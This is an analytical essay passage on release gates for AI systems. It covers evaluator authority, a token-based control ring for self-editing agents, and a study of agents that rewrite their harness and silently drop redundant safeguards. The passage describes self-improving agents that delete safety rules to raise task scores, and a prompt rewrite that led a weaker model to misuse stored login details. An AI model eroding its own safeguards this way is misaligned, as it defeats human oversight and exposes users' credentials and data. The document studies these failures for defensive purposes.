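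Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. For a release gate, this is the more serious problem. METR can publish an alarm, but no rule requires Anthropic to hold a release in response. Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, but does not yet require them to finish before the board sees the report. Anthropic could give the evaluators a real part in the gate by committing in advance to wait for their findings and to let someone with no stake in the release decide whether the company has addressed them.

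### A gate that can only tighten its own rules

An agent that edits its own instructions needs a release decision for every edit, because each edit produces a slightly different agent. People can't review every edit carefully, so designers automate much of the decision.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, built such gates into Antahkarana, software for running agents that keep learning. A component called the control ring checks every action an agent proposes and issues a single-use token for each one it allows. The agent's tools work only with a matching token.

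The system may propose changes to the ring's rules, such as a lower risk threshold or a new category of blocked actions. The format for these changes cannot refer to the software that checks them, so a proposal cannot weaken that software. The software determines whether a change makes the rules stricter or looser, regardless of how the proposal describes it. A stricter rule takes effect automatically if it passes a fixed set of tests, while a looser one needs a person's approval. Each proposal also includes a prediction of its effects on recorded cases, and the gate rejects the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

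In Soni's demonstration, the system responded to some near misses by lowering one of the ring's warning thresholds from 0.80 to 0.59. This applies the one-directional rule to the gate's own settings and has the same weakness. A forger who can stage near misses might push the thresholds down until the gate interferes with ordinary work. Soni tests each new threshold on recorded cases, where it must catch more dangers without raising more false alarms, but this protects harmless work only to the extent that the recorded cases resemble it.

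Soni also tests the checker that verifies the system's safety rules, because a checker that finds no faults might be unable to find any. Soni gives it deliberately broken versions of the system, which it must reject. On the correct version, the checker examined all 291 states that a simplified model of the control logic can reach, and found no way for an action to reach a tool without a token. On a broken version that allowed such a bypass, it found a four-step example. It also found an eight-step example of an agent acting after its supervisor had stopped it, and a five-step example of a token working twice. If a later change left the checker unable to find faults, these tests would fail.

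A later version lets the system improve its abilities as well as its rules. The gate ignores how confident the model sounds and adopts a change only if it increases the number of verified correct answers and passes attack tests. In one run, this raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate also rejected a change that only inflated the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. The model's results counted towards adopting the change, but the model could not grade them or alter the standard.

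That result comes from a single run, and Soni acknowledges that all the paper's figures come from its own tests. The proofs cover small models of the control logic but not the learned component that assigns risk scores. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the control ring will issue a valid token for it.

### How safeguards disappear while test results stay good

A gate that adopts only genuine improvements can still make an agent less safe. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) examines agents that rewrite their *harness*, the prompts and rules around a fixed model. Harnesses often contain overlapping safeguards. If two rules each stop an agent from using another person's password, deleting one has almost no visible effect because the other still works. The paper calls this a *masked* deletion. The gate judges the change only by how many tasks the agent completes.

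They measure what the harness has lost by its *margin*. Let T be the set of safeguards in a harness and h(T) the share of risky tasks in which the agent does harm. The harness counts as protected if h(T) is at most 5%. Its margin is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }

If either password rule is enough by itself and nothing else is, the margin is 2. Deleting one rule cuts the margin to 1, although harm may stay near zero. A safety test measures harm, h(T), not the margin, m(T). After a masked deletion, harm is still at most 5%, so a test with four risky tasks detects new harm at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the time. The researchers' measurements put the detection rate at about 6%.

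So et al. used two simulated settings, each with four written safeguards. In one, the agent's notes contained another user's login details. In the other, a routine clean-up could delete data still in use. They measured the harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards and ran 411 improvement loops. In most loops, each round tested a proposal to delete one safeguard, and the gate compared the harness with and without it on a fresh batch of tasks, usually 40.

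These are the results for five gates in the login setting, with six loops each:

| The gate accepts a change if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Login misuse after a switch to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It also causes no new harm in about four risky tasks | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It also stays protected, with no new harm, in 120 risky tasks | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
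| It completes more tasks and would stay protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain in completed tasks is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With 120 risky tasks per version, the third gate kept the agent safe under the original model but let most harnesses lose spare protection. The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on one rule, the label showing whose login details each note contained. Harnesses without that rule led to frequent misuse. The difference between harnesses was small under two stronger models, so the danger arises mainly when a company moves its harness to a cheaper model without retesting it.

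The significance test did best because the safeguards in this setting hardly affected how many tasks the agent completed, so few deletions brought a significant gain. It fails when a safeguard gets in the way of useful work, because deleting it then brings a real improvement. The chance that the test accepts a deletion is roughly

Φ(g√n / σ − 1.645)

where g is the average gain per task, σ is how much the gain varies between tasks, n is the number of tasks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If g is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the chance is 23% with 20 tasks, 35% with 40 and 71% with 120. A larger test is better at detecting the benefit of removing a safeguard. The experiments confirmed this. When one safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed protected with 20-task batches, and all six became unprotected with 40-task batches.

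One remedy is to stop the agent from editing safety rules, much as Soni requires a person to approve looser ones. This worked well in a few trials, but it depends on knowing which text affects safety. GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, kept every login rule word for word, yet in two of three runs it rewrote another part of the harness to tell the agent to use the stored login details. The original model still followed the safety rules with these two harnesses, but with Qwen3-30B they led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 runs of the original harness.

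The other remedy is the fourth gate in the table, which tests each new version with one safeguard missing at a time. It kept every harness protected in the planted-deletion tests where the researchers tried it. But in the clean-up setting, it reduced task success by 35 percentage points because it kept safeguards that slowed the agent down. It also did not detect when an agent weakened a rule's wording without deleting the rule.

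The researchers planted most of the deletions, so their results show what these gates miss, but not how often self-improving agents lose safeguards in practice.

### What else could clear a model

A strict one-directional rule would count every success at a dangerous task and ignore every failure. Since every capability test depends on what the model does, no such test could clear a model, and a developer would have to treat a small, weak model like its most powerful one. Adding safeguards doesn't fully solve the problem, because the evidence that they work also consists of failures, in this case failed attacks.

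There is good reason not to ignore all failures, but some deserve more trust than others. A model may benefit from failing a test for dangerous abilities. A hired attacker's failure to find weaknesses is better evidence because the attacker is rewarded for each one found, though an attacker might still hide a discovery to sell or use later.

A gate also doesn't have to settle every case. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The list may include or omit programs that belong to neither group. A developer could similarly clear a model whose size and training make a dangerous ability implausible, and require safeguards whenever it cannot rule that ability out. Where doubt remains, a fixed cap on the number of users limits the harm from a mistake.

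Supporters of safety cases would judge the evidence as a whole. For the coding agent, the claim that an update does not leak passwords might rest on a design that keeps passwords out of its reach, the evaluation server's results, and monitoring after release. The agent's clean test would add support, but the claim wouldn't depend on it alone.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and criticise how AI researchers have adapted them. In their view, AI safety cases too often rely on the developer having found no problems when the model was ready for release. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its tests. Feakins and colleagues therefore want AI developers to identify hazards early and collect evidence throughout a model's life.

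They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks. But the developer writes the argument and usually wants the release, so a reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence, including results the developer left out.

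Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* automates part of this process. Each safety claim becomes a record containing a measured value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the component. Before deployment, software checks the records against a written policy and blocks the system if a required value is too low. One possible rule gives a combined system the lowest score among its components, so models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 together get 0.6.

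A safety case could also expose the loss of a redundant safeguard. Suppose the company's case includes the claim that two separate rules each prevent the agent from misusing passwords. Deleting either rule makes that claim false, even if the agent's test scores improve and nobody observes any harm. The gate could then block the change, if the agent cannot edit the list of claims.
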